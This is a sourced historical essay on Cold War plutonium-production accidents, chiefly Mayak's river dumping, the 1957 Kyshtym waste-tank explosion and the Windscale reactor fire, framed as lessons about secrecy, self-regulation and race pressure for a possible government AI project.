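# Cold War Nuclear Production Accidents and What They Imply for Safety in a State AI Project Under Race Pressure

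## How nuclear weapons material was made and who answered for safety

During the Cold War the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built large factories to make plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the metals whose atoms split in a nuclear explosion. Several of these factories had serious accidents. A reactor caught fire, a waste tank blew up, plutonium workshops burned, and operators set off chain reactions by pouring a solution into the wrong vessel. These were production accidents, which happen while making weapons material or hardware, not while testing or using the weapon. The American and Soviet space programmes, which raced each other over the same years, had similar accidents. Governments hid some of the accidents for decades, often from people living downwind.

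The nuclear record is also relevant to a state AI project, meaning an effort owned or directed by a government, possibly through contractors, to build the most capable AI systems. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. People draw the comparison because, although the technologies have little in common, such a project would probably share several organisational features with the nuclear programmes: a foreign rival, secret work, private firms serving a single government customer, and builders who learn about the hazards as they go.

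### From uranium ore to liquid waste

Plutonium barely exists in nature, so the weapons programmes had to make it from uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996), an official account of the American plants and their waste, estimates that miners dug roughly 1,000 tons of ore for each kilogram of plutonium. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium 238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and most of the rest is uranium 235, which can. Metalworkers formed the uranium into short rods called slugs and sealed each one in a thin metal jacket called cladding. The cladding kept the cooling water from touching the uranium and kept the radioactive products inside.

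Inside a reactor, atoms of uranium 235 split and release neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more uranium 235 and keep the reaction going. Uranium 238 absorbs others and turns into plutonium 239 over the following days. The reactors at Hanford, the first American plutonium site, in Washington State, were large blocks of graphite with horizontal channels. Operators pushed fresh fuel slugs in at the front until the irradiated ones fell out at the back. Savannah River, the second site, in South Carolina, used tanks of heavy water instead. Long irradiation spoils the plutonium for weapons, because some of the plutonium 239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium 240. Operators therefore removed the fuel after converting only a small part of it, and the two sites processed hundreds of thousands of tons of uranium to obtain about 100 metric tons of plutonium.

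The main danger in a reactor is loss of cooling. Splitting atoms releases heat, and the fragments release more as they decay, even after operators stop the chain reaction. If cooling fails, the fuel can overheat, burst its cladding and let the fragments escape. Air cooling adds a fire hazard because the air that cools the graphite and uranium can also help them burn.

Those fragments, called fission products, make irradiated fuel so radioactive that an unshielded person nearby would soon receive a lethal dose. Workers at the chemical separation plants handled the fuel by remote control from behind lead glass and thick concrete. They dissolved it in acid and extracted the plutonium and uranium, leaving the fission products in the liquid.

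Work with these solutions carried the risk of a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction that exposes people nearby to a burst of radiation. This can happen when enough plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place. Less is needed in water, because hydrogen slows neutrons and slow neutrons split atoms more readily, so about half a kilogram of plutonium in solution can be enough. The container's shape also matters, because more neutrons escape from a tall, thin vessel than from a squat one. Safety depended heavily on rules about which vessels to use and how much to put in them, and one worker using an unsuitable container could cause an accident.

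Most American plutonium then went to Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, Colorado, where machinists shaped it into warhead parts. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and inhaling even a tiny amount is dangerous. The machinists worked through rubber gloves fixed to the walls of sealed gloveboxes. Ventilation kept the pressure inside the boxes lower than in the room, so that any leak ran inwards, and where necessary, inert gas kept the metal from igniting. A fire that burned through the gloves or the ventilation filters could carry plutonium out with the smoke.

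The liquid left over from separation was the most lasting problem. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Linking Legacies* (1997), a study Congress ordered, waste from chemical separation accounts for more than 85 percent of the radioactivity that American weapons production generated. The plants stored the worst of it in underground tanks. This waste generates heat, and in some tanks it gives off hydrogen or forms other compounds that can explode, so operators need to know what each tank holds. American crews often filled tanks without first sampling the waste. By 1996 the Department knew or suspected that 67 tanks at Hanford had leaked. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, a waste tank exploded in 1957.

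Some of this burden came from starting quickly with the process available. The 1997 study found that the waste from each unit of dissolved metal fell about a hundredfold between 1945 and 1960, as newer chemical methods replaced the wartime one. In April 1948 a twelve-man safety board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the American plants the year before. The board wrote that people may have taken risks in the wartime haste on the understanding that better controls would come later, and that disposal by existing methods, "if continued for decades, presents the gravest of problems." It also found that the AEC had almost no regular measurements of pollution in the streams below its plants. Ignorance therefore explains part of what followed, but the AEC was warned early. By the U.S. Department of Energy's own later account, production and testing came ahead of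 waste because of the arms race.

### Curies and sieverts

Two units come up throughout the history of these accidents. The curie measures an amount of radioactive material by how fast its atoms decay. One curie is 37 billion decays a second, or 37 billion becquerels. Most household smoke detectors sold today contain a millionth of a curie or less, according to the *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear work in the United States.

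The sievert measures the radiation dose a person receives, and one sievert is 100 rem. An average American receives about 6 thousandths of a sievert a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine. A dose of 5 sieverts would within a month kill about half the people exposed to it, according to the British government's guide *Ionising radiation* (2011).

Converting a quantity in curies to a dose in sieverts requires knowing where the material went. The radioactive source in a smoke detector on the ceiling gives a household almost no dose, but the NRC estimates that someone who swallowed it would receive 600 millirem (0.006 sieverts), about as much as an American normally gets in a year. The harm from a large release likewise depends on where wind and water carry the material and who breathes or eats it.

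### Who owned, ran and checked the plants

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to remove atomic energy from the army's control. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, the agency came to have three legal duties: to make and test weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to keep that power safe. It gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion. Contractors did most of the work. In 1952 they employed about 135,000 people, while the AEC employed about 6,700. General Electric operated Hanford, the chemical company Du Pont operated Savannah River, and Union Carbide operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

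The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the nuclear field to private companies and required them to obtain licences, but it exempted the AEC's own weapons plants. Licensing was a way to control firms entering a former government monopoly, and the AEC already owned the weapons plants and could give their operators orders. The AEC promised to run its reactors in a way that protected workers and the public, but it kept the right to depart from its standards "when overriding national security considerations dictate." Its director of regulation could advise on the safety of AEC-owned reactors but had no jurisdiction over them. The AEC could therefore run a reactor at Hanford on its own judgement, without the regulatory approval that a power company needed.

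Congress oversaw the AEC solely through the eighteen-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and by the early 1960s the committee authorised the agency's entire budget. In civilian nuclear power, though, the committee often used these strong powers to push for speed. Walker reports that it frequently complained about licensing procedures and regulatory requirements as obstacles to development. His evidence concerns power stations, so it supports only an inference that the committee was also unlikely to press the weapons plants to slow down.

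In 1975 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulating civilian nuclear power. The weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, and in 1977 to the Department of Energy (DOE). The reform separated the regulation of commercial reactors from their promotion, but the agency that produced weapons material still judged its own safety.

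The Soviet arrangement was simpler and more closed. A directorate attached to the Soviet cabinet ran the programme from 1945 to 1953, and the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building ran it from then until 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* traces the succession from these bodies to the Russian ministry of 1992, which both developed nuclear weapons and oversaw nuclear safety. The Soviet government did not appoint a state committee to oversee nuclear safety until the 1980s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group, notes in its profile *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological, and Nuclear Oversight (Rostekhnadzor)* that even Russia's present regulator has no responsibility for military sites.

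Britain's Ministry of Supply built the country's first plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. In 1954 Parliament transferred them to a new public body, the Atomic Energy Authority. The Authority made plutonium, designed the weapons and developed reactors for electricity, and its own staff decided whether the work was safe. Britain had no outside inspectorate to license reactors until after the Windscale fire of 1957.

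### The race from 1945 to 1958

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and August 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium device in New Mexico, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first nuclear device |
| October 1952 | Britain explodes its first |
| November 1952 | The United States tests the first full-scale hydrogen bomb design |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that draws part of its power from fusion; a true hydrogen bomb follows in November 1955 |
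| November 1957 | Britain has its first success with a hydrogen bomb |
| November 1958 | All three countries stop testing, until the Soviet Union resumes in September 1961 |

Each of these steps increased the demand on the plants. Only a year after it opened, Mayak supplied parts for the 1949 Soviet device, according to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*. The United States responded to the Soviet test with a large expansion and had established all its major weapons sites by the mid-1950s. It duplicated some sites so that trouble at one would not interrupt production. Hydrogen bombs added a demand for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that also comes from reactors.

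The prospect of the 1958 test moratorium acted as a deadline for Britain. Ministers feared that a ban might come before the country had a working hydrogen bomb, so they pressed the Authority for material while there was still time to test.

### Four conditions to follow through the cases

Race pressure, the pressure to go faster because a rival might get there first, is the most obvious possible cause. It was present at Mayak, where the historian Kate Brown describes operators hurrying to end the American monopoly while managers skimped on training and radiation monitoring. But plants also had accidents after years of routine running, with no particular deadline. Complacency, the loss of care that comes from long operation without disaster, may explain those better. The two causes call for different remedies, so it matters when an accident happened and what the production schedule was at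 the time.

Secrecy took the form of classification, which restricted information to people with clearance and a need to know it, and compartmentation, which split the work so that each group knew only its own part. Jack Weaver, who started at Rocky Flats in 1961, recalled in the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 account that workers did not discuss the job even among themselves, and on the factory floor used single letters instead of the metals' names. At Mayak, Brown found, security officials made workers memorise blueprints and kept them ignorant of the dangers of what they handled. Soviet secrecy outlasted the arms race. According to Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, it lifted only in 1995, and Russia still did not publish how much material it had made for weapons.

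Outside oversight means safety review by a body that does not answer to the producer and is not judged on output. It can be weak because no such body exists, as in the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, or because the body lacks stop authority. Stop authority is the power to halt work on safety grounds without the producer's consent. The AEC's director of regulation lacked that power over the weapons reactors, and he also worked for the producer.

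A self-regulating producer decides whether its own work is safe. In these programmes self-regulation usually went together with weak outside oversight, but a producer with its own safety staff may also face a strong outside inspector. In the 1950s all three countries combined self-regulation with weak oversight, secrecy and urgency, so comparing the countries cannot show which of the four caused the damage. Comparisons between plants, and between earlier and later years at the same plant, are more informative.

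## Mayak: haste, waste and the 1957 tank explosion

Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, directed the construction of Mayak between 1945 and 1948. Prisoners did much of the building. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) gives a reported figure of 70,000 inmates from twelve labour camps, while *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) gives about 40,000. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the chemical separation plant delivered its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, six months before the first Soviet nuclear test. Officials adopted general sanitary standards in 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009).

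### Waste in the Techa river

The plant apparently had no intermediate store for its most radioactive liquid waste until 1953. From 1949 it discharged waste into the Techa, a small river that drains the site. The usual estimate is about 76 million cubic metres of liquid containing 2.7 million curies (10^17 becquerels). According to Standring and colleagues, 98 percent of that radioactivity was released between December 1949 and November 1951. They also report that a later reassessment from plant records found the total is probably too low because it leaves out much short-lived material.

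In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. Many drank from the river, and they also washed and fished in it and watered their cattle and gardens from it. Nobody warned them. In the summer of 1951 a survey team found spots on the riverbank at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 kilometres below the outlet, where a person would receive about 0.05 sieverts an hour, as much as an average American now receives in eight years.

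The authorities then acted fairly quickly at Metlino and slowly elsewhere. They banned the use of river water at Metlino in August 1951, but the other villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954, according to Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*. Between 1953 and 1961 the authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the upper river. They evacuated Metlino in 1956, after its residents had received most of their dose, and did not move Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres downstream.

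Soviet instruments measured radiation in roentgens, and recent papers use the gray. For the radiation that mattered most at Mayak, 100 roentgens, 1 gray and 1 sievert are nearly the same dose, so all doses here are given in sieverts. Cochran and colleagues cite an average dose of 1.4 sieverts at Metlino. Shishkina and colleagues recalculated doses for 48,036 people exposed to the river, the 1957 explosion or both, and found a typical lifetime dose of 0.21 sieverts to the bone marrow but only 0.03 to the stomach. The difference comes mainly from strontium 90, which the body stores in bone as it does calcium. These figures are rough, and one person's true marrow dose could easily be a third of the estimate or three times as much.

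Race pressure helps explain why Mayak began separating plutonium before it had a proper place for the waste, but it explains less well why the discharges went on for two years. Hanford, which Mayak's planners apparently took as their model, also began in haste, yet its crews put the worst waste into tanks. After the 1951 survey measured the damage, Mayak's managers found another outlet for the waste by September. No monitoring data exist for the river in the plant's first three years. An earlier survey might have spared the villages much of their exposure without reducing plutonium production, but no outside body existed to demand one.

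The new outlet was Lake Karachay, a shallow 45-hectare lake with no outflow. This took the waste away from the villages' drinking water, but the plant went on using the lake for decades. Cochran and colleagues report that by 1990 Karachay held about 120 million curies of caesium 137 and strontium 90. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster released less than 3 million curies of the same two substances. A person on the shore near the discharge point would have received a lethal dose within an hour.

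In 1967, a dry winter exposed part of the lake bed, and wind carried dust containing about 600 curies of radioactivity as far as 75 kilometres. It fell on 63 settlements with 41,500 people. The doses were small by Mayak's standards, averaging 0.013 sieverts for those living nearest. But managers had chosen the lake as a stopgap 16 years earlier, and the rush for the first bomb cannot explain why they were still relying on it.

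### How the tank exploded

The store that opened in 1953 was a steel-lined concrete trench about 2 kilometres from the separation plant. It held 20 stainless steel tanks (some accounts say 16), each with room for 300 cubic metres of liquid. The plant kept the liquid partly as raw material. It let the liquid cool for about a year, then processed it again to recover more plutonium and uranium.

The tanks stood in cooling water, which flowed through the gap between each tank and the trench wall. Cochran and colleagues, drawing on an article by Soviet nuclear officials, describe how this arrangement broke down:

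1. Some of the monitoring instruments failed. The radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and repair them.
2. As liquid evaporated, the tanks grew lighter and floated upwards. This broke the seals on the pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water.
3. The cooling water now needed treatment, but the plant had too little capacity to treat it. Operators therefore switched to cooling the tanks only periodically.
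4. Cooling failed altogether in a tank that had no working instruments, and its contents began to dry out.

In *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, the Russian chemists Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) give a more damaging version of the last step. In their account, the tank's heat exchanger developed a fault in 1956 that its design made impossible to repair, and staff shut it off. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and for over a year nobody tried to restore the cooling.

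The explosion risk came from the Soviet separation process, which left up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate in each litre of waste. The two salts are fairly safe together while dissolved, but once dry they form a mixture of fuel and oxidiser, rather like gunpowder. The nitrate gives off oxygen when hot, and the acetate burns in it. When Kabakchi and colleagues heated samples of about a tenth of a gram, a mixture with 30 percent acetate reacted violently at 385°C, while one with 10 percent reacted slowly and gave off much less heat.

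The tank exploded at 4:20 in the afternoon on Sunday 29 September 1957, when its contents had reached about 350°C. Sources disagree about whether heat alone set off the salts or a faulty instrument gave a spark, but in every account the tank had to lose its cooling and dry out first. Estimates of the force also differ widely. Cochran and colleagues report the equivalent of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues calculated 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT for 30 tonnes of dried salt, enough to burst the tank and throw its contents a kilometre up.

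The blast threw the concrete lid 25 metres and released 70 to 80 tonnes of waste containing about 20 million curies. Roughly 18 million curies fell within 5 kilometres. The wind carried the other 2 million north-north-east, contaminating a strip about 300 kilometres long within 11 hours. About 270,000 people lived in areas where strontium-90 in the soil was now at least twice the normal level.

The plant's early design looks like the work of people building quickly with little experience. Nobody could repair the coolers and instruments, and there was too little capacity to treat the cooling water. However, no document shows that a deadline dictated any of this. Running a tank for over a year without cooling is better described as neglect than haste. By 1957 the Soviet Union had had the atomic bomb for eight years and a true hydrogen bomb for almost two, and the accounts of the accident mention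 no deadline that kept managers from restoring the cooling. Complacency is only partly the right word, because the store was just four years old and had already had many problems.

The ministry that owned Mayak also regulated it, and investigated the explosion itself. Its commission blamed the head of the separation plant and his chief engineer for grossly violating the storage rules, and the director lost his post. The finding may have been fair, but it did not explain why the ministry had accepted coolers that nobody could repair, or why nobody independent had checked the calculation.

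### Soldiers, prisoners and villagers

The people nearest the blast were mostly conscripts and convicts. In *Авария 1957 года* ("The 1957 accident"), Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues (2019) used Mayak's archives to count about 5,100 people on the site who received radiation as the cloud passed. Of these, 3,115 were military construction workers, 1,002 were prisoners in a labour camp, 730 were guard troops and only 228 were shift workers from the plants. Staff in the main workshops wore dosimeters and protective clothing, but the others had neither, and no one told them what had happened. The camp and barracks lay about 3 kilometres downwind. The next day, as officers finished moving people out, an hour there would have given a person a nuclear worker's permitted yearly dose.

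Production continued, and over the next two years about 38,500 people, including those caught in the cloud, worked on the emergency response and clean-up at the site. They covered the ground around the store with clean soil, scraped roads and hosed down roofs. To make the work possible, the ministry raised the daily dose limit at the three worst-affected plants sixteenfold. A worker who reached 0.25 sieverts spent three months in clean conditions and then went back. Some 10,500 people received between 0.25 and 0.3 sieverts.

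Outside the fence, the authorities emptied 22 villages in stages.

| Date of evacuation | Villages | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 October 1957 | 3 | about 1,100 |
| June 1958 | 7 | 2,280 |
| August 1958 to July 1959 | 12 | 8,300 |

Cochran and colleagues count 6,500 people in the second wave, and published totals range from 10,200 to nearly 11,700. By any of these counts, most evacuees waited at least eight months.

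The local press suggested that the strange colours in the sky on the evening of the explosion were polar lights, according to the Environment & Society Portal, an online collection of environmental history. Officials then ordered peasants to slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plough their land, without explaining why.

Official silence increased villagers' doses. They ate the 1957 harvest, which had been lying in the open or in poorly covered stores when the cloud passed over. Only one laboratory in the two nearest provinces could measure radioactivity in food, and it belonged to Mayak. Inspectors had no permitted limits until May 1958, and in two years they withdrew only 2 to 3 percent of a year's food and fodder. Police later guarded a closed zone of 700 square kilometres, but people kept using parts of it because they were short of clean pasture and no one had officially told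 them the land was contaminated.

Estimates of the average radiation dose in the three villages evacuated first differ by a factor of about two. Standring and colleagues give 0.57 sieverts to the bone marrow. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from Mayak's closed city, cites 0.65 to 1.3 sieverts from external radiation alone. Doses fell steeply with distance. Russian researchers later followed 21,427 villagers, whose average dose was 0.078 sieverts to the marrow and 0.028 to the stomach.

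### Did 200 people die?

The published medical and dose studies do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that 200 or more people died of radiation sickness soon after the explosion. Doctors examined people from the three nearest villages within days or weeks, and another 2,055 evacuated villagers within ten months. They found lowered blood counts, which later recovered, but no cases of acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose over a short time. *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, Johnston's entry in a database of radiation accidents, lists no confirmed casualties.

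The high death tolls seem to come from informants. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* mentions a CIA file, public since 1977, in which Soviet sources spoke of hundreds killed. The exiled biochemist Zhores Medvedev, who brought the accident to wide attention in the West, also wrote of hundreds of deaths. Nobody could check these figures while the Soviet government denied the accident.

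The case against the claim is weakest for the soldiers and prisoners, because those medical examinations covered villagers. Vasilenko and colleagues calculate a combined dose for the soldiers and prisoners that averages roughly 0.9 sieverts per person, enough to make some people ill but well short of the 5 sieverts that kill about half of those exposed. Most of them wore no dosimeter, so the dose had to be reconstructed, and a few may have received much more. But two hundred early deaths would require a large group to have received several times the calculated average.

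Later deaths from cancer are more plausible and harder to count. Researchers followed the 21,427 villagers for 50 years and attributed about 26 of their 1,039 deaths from solid cancers to radiation. That estimate is barely distinguishable from zero and depends heavily on the people with the highest doses. Naseer's account of the explosion gives a higher estimate of 49 to 55 deaths, but this comes from research on people living along the Techa. An earlier study of the riverside villages found 37 cases of leukaemia where researchers expected between 14 and 23. Neither estimate of deaths covers the soldiers or the clean-up workers. Among villagers, the routine dumping of 1949 to 1951 probably killed more people than the explosion did.

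### What changed and what stayed secret

Some changes did follow outside the plant. According to Naseer, the food limits of 1958 were the first of their kind anywhere. In 1963 the authorities merged small farms in the contaminated area into large ones that specialised in meat. They also banned grain and vegetable growing there and restricted milk. Strontium in the farms' milk fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level. The reforms lasted and worked, even though the people they protected did not know the reason for them.

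It is harder to say what the explosion changed inside Mayak. By the early 1990s the plant was converting its concentrated waste into compounds that dissolve poorly and storing them in tanks with working instruments. It had also begun turning liquid waste into glass, but Soviet engineers had started developing that process in the mid-1950s, before the explosion. The plant continued to discharge less concentrated waste into Lake Karachay, including about 800,000 curies in 1992. The ministry that produced the plutonium also kept its authority over safety.

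The cover-up lasted almost 32 years. Doctors in Chelyabinsk monitored the exposed villagers throughout and drew up their first general conclusions in 1975, but these did not appear in open publications until 1990. The Soviet news agency Tass acknowledged the explosion on 16 June 1989. According to Deseret News, it did so in a brief report on a dispute in Chelyabinsk over a proposed nuclear power station. Tass quoted Boris Nikipelov, a first deputy minister in the ministry that ran Mayak, and said the government had kept the accident secret because it happened at a military plant. A fuller report went to the International Atomic Energy Agency in July, according to ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia.

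Even the admission understated the accident. Tass reported a release of 2 million curies, which counted only the radioactivity that left the site. The 105-kilometre trail it described roughly matches the area that officials had judged unsafe to live on, which was about a twentieth of the area with measurable contamination. Tass also said that more than 10,000 people had left "urgently", when only about 1,100 had left within two weeks. In the accounts that reached American newspapers, it did not mention the soldiers and prisoners. Thirty years later, Vasilenko and colleagues were still working with newly opened archives, and the dose records of about 13,500 military and civilian builders had been kept only in paper form.

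## Windscale: a reactor fire, a censored inquiry and a partial reform

Eleven days after the tank explosion at Mayak, one of the two plutonium reactors at Windscale caught fire. The British public heard about it within days. The government published an account of the causes within a month but kept the full findings secret until 1988. After the fire, Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate but exempted the organisation that had run the reactor.

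### A core altered for the hydrogen bomb

Britain designed its reactors alone because a 1946 American law had ended the two countries' wartime partnership. A water-cooled reactor needed a wide empty zone around it in case the cooling failed, and *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) reports that the planners had no site large enough. They chose air cooling instead. Air passed through channels in a block of graphite, over uranium in aluminium casings, and out through a chimney about 120 metres high.

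The physicist John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, pointed out that if the uranium caught fire, radioactive material would go straight up the chimney, and he insisted on filters. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty-two years on* recounts that construction was well under way by then, so builders had to put the filters at the top of the chimney, where engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies".

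In 1950, before the reactors started, new calculations showed that the fuel casings would absorb too many neutrons, and staff clipped metal from about a million cooling fins by hand to stay on schedule. Lowry (2017) takes this from *Windscale 1957*, the standard history of the fire, by Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme.

In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and Windscale had to make tritium as well as plutonium. Operators loaded the core with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, because lithium produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Both metals burn easily. The lithium took neutrons from the chain reaction, so engineers compensated with slightly enriched uranium and less metal in the fuel casings. Other cartridges held bismuth, which became polonium 210 for bomb triggers. The core now differed from the original specification, as Sky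 History's *Windscale fire nuclear disaster* notes. The designers had placed the thermometers where they expected the core to be hottest, but the hottest parts were now elsewhere.

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. When the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms slip back and release the energy as heat, which can overheat the fuel if too much comes at once. Physicists call this stored energy Wigner energy after Eugene Wigner, who warned the British about it on a visit, according to *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011).

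Windscale's engineers had made no provision for the energy that built up in the graphite, so they improvised a procedure called annealing. They reduced the cooling, ran the reactor at low power to warm the graphite, and let the energy release spread through the core. Annealing did not always reach every part of the core, and it interrupted production. By 1957 managers had lengthened the gaps between annealings, which gave the energy longer to build up.

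Race pressure therefore clearly affected the condition of the reactor, but it does not explain everything, because air cooling and stored energy were dangerous before anyone asked for tritium. The managers also had warning. In October 1953 Sir Christopher Hinton, who ran the production plants, said publicly that engineers needed to learn more about reactor safety and the effects of an accident.

### The fire

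Operators began annealing the first reactor on Monday 7 October 1957. The next morning the energy release seemed to be ending too early, so they heated the core again. Temperatures rose faster than expected, and the damage probably began then. The official inquiry concluded that some fuel had overheated and burst its casing, which exposed the uranium to air. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Arnold thought the evidence did not settle the matter, because the fire might have started in one of the tritium cartridges, which were there for the hydrogen bomb programme and supplied some of the fire's fuel.

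On Thursday 10 October, part of the core was still getting hotter when it should have been cooling. Operators turned on the fans, which fed a fire that had probably been burning for two days. Detectors in the chimney then registered radioactivity. The staff learned what was wrong only when they opened a fuel channel and saw the uranium glowing.

The staff tried to blow the fire out with more air, which made it bigger. Carbon dioxide also failed. By Friday about 11 tons of uranium were burning, and the remaining option was water. Very hot metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave hydrogen, which might have exploded and broken the reactor open. Tom Tuohy, the deputy works manager, had climbed some 80 feet to the top of the reactor to look inside, and he took charge of the hosing. He later told the inquiry, "We were quite honestly frightened of the water." The water did not cause an explosion,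 but it did not put out the fire until the staff also shut off the fans.

### Iodine, polonium and the milk ban

The reactor's instruments recorded little about what escaped. In *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, Garland and Wakeford (2007) reconstructed the release from weather records and contamination measurements. They found two peaks of about equal size, on Thursday night and Friday morning. The current estimates are 1,800 trillion becquerels (about 49,000 curies) of iodine 131 and about 42 trillion becquerels (1,100 curies) of polonium 210. Garland and Wakeford consider such estimates accurate to within a factor of about two. The filters prevented a much worse release, though they stopped dust better than iodine vapour.

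The most urgent danger was radioactive iodine, which cows eat with the grass and children drink in the milk, and which the thyroid gland concentrates. Within days the Atomic Energy Authority set a limit of 3,700 becquerels per litre of milk, intended to keep a child's thyroid dose below 0.2 sieverts. Officials stopped sales of milk from an area that grew to 500 square kilometres. The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected district, and some three million litres of milk was thrown away, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024).

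The ban worked fairly well. If everyone had obeyed it, it would have halved the total thyroid dose in the surrounding county, but some people evidently kept drinking local milk. Scientists measured 29 children downwind and found typical doses of a few hundredths of a sievert and a highest dose of 0.16. An unmeasured child could have received as much as 0.36. Even so, British officials measured the milk, set a limit and told farmers about it sooner than Soviet officials evacuated most of the villages near Mayak.

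They were less open about polonium. *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*, an official account of the fallout published in 1960, left it out, according to the epidemiologist Richard Wakeford. Mentioning it would have drawn attention to the bomb triggers. For years, anyone who used that account to estimate the health effects was missing one of the most harmful substances in the cloud.

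### Estimates of the deaths

No one has traced a particular death to the fire's radiation. Researchers estimate the number of deaths by adding up the doses across Britain and Europe, most of them tiny, and multiplying the total by a risk per unit of dose. They assume that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, which no study of the fire could confirm.

The older estimate by this method was about 200 extra cancers, about half of them fatal. A news report that La Gazette Nucléaire reprinted in 2007 gave about 240 cases, based on the larger release. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* gives the same figures as deaths, probably by mistake. They more likely mean 100 to 120 deaths over several decades. The article is right that nobody could detect such a number statistically, because about 153,500 people died of cancer in the United Kingdom in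 2005 alone.

Thyroid cancer is a better test because it is rare and the exposed children are known. An earlier calculation had predicted about 60 cases across Europe, including about eight in the affected parts of the county. McNally and colleagues traced children born there between 1950 and 1958 and looked for thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020. They found five cases among the 4,709 from the more contaminated areas, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. They found none among the 643 from the worst area. These results make a large excess unlikely, but the numbers are too small to rule out about four extra cases, and the study excludes cancers before 1981.

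In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues followed 470 men for 50 years after they had fought the fire or helped clean up. The men's death rate from circulatory disease was higher than the national rate but no higher than the rate in north-west England, where such deaths are common. Later, some volunteers from another plant who had joined the clean-up alleged that managers had put making the reactor safe ahead of protecting them.

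### What Penney found and Macmillan withheld

The inquiry was internal and took less than two weeks. The Authority appointed it on 15 October, it began work on 17 October, and the Authority had its report on 28 October (Hansard, 1957). Its chairman, Sir William Penney, sat on the Authority's board and led the group that designed Britain's nuclear weapons, so he was in effect the customer for Windscale's tritium. The other members were the deputy director of the Authority's research laboratory and two professors who advised the Authority. The National Archives lists the Authority's own secretary as secretary to the inquiry.

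Penney's report was frank. It identified poor instruments, unclear responsibilities and the lack of a proper operating manual for annealing, as well as the decision to heat the core a second time. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then concealed it. In an interview with Barnaby (1998) in *No stranger to fall-out*, Arnold said she later found Macmillan's copy in the files at Downing Street. He had marked every page in red, she said, although his private secretary had told him it was too technical to be worth reading.

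Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, and he feared that the report would help American opponents of a deal. Wakeford gives the same explanation in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017). The two governments signed their agreement in 1958. Papers released thirty years later suggest another motive. According to *Windscale accident papers released* (Learning on Screen, 1988), Macmillan ordered a rewrite after officials warned that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. The worst passages concerned bad management rather than bomb design, so neither motive was military secrecy in the ordinary sense.

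The public version, a government White Paper, appeared on 8 November, the day Britain carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test. Macmillan told the House of Commons that it contained a "less technical version" of Penney's findings (Hansard, 1957). He described the accident as a routine maintenance operation that had gone wrong, said there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone, and did not mention tritium or polonium. He also said the accident had no bearing on the new power stations, which was largely reasonable because those reactors were cooled by carbon dioxide in a closed circuit instead of by air.

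The White Paper disclosed faults beyond the control room. It blamed poor management and faulty instruments as well as human error, according to the BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire*. Arnold complained that it still put too much blame on the staff. She called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and thought the men had acted bravely with inadequate equipment. A well-known man, whom she would not name, pressed her to remove that defence of them from her book.

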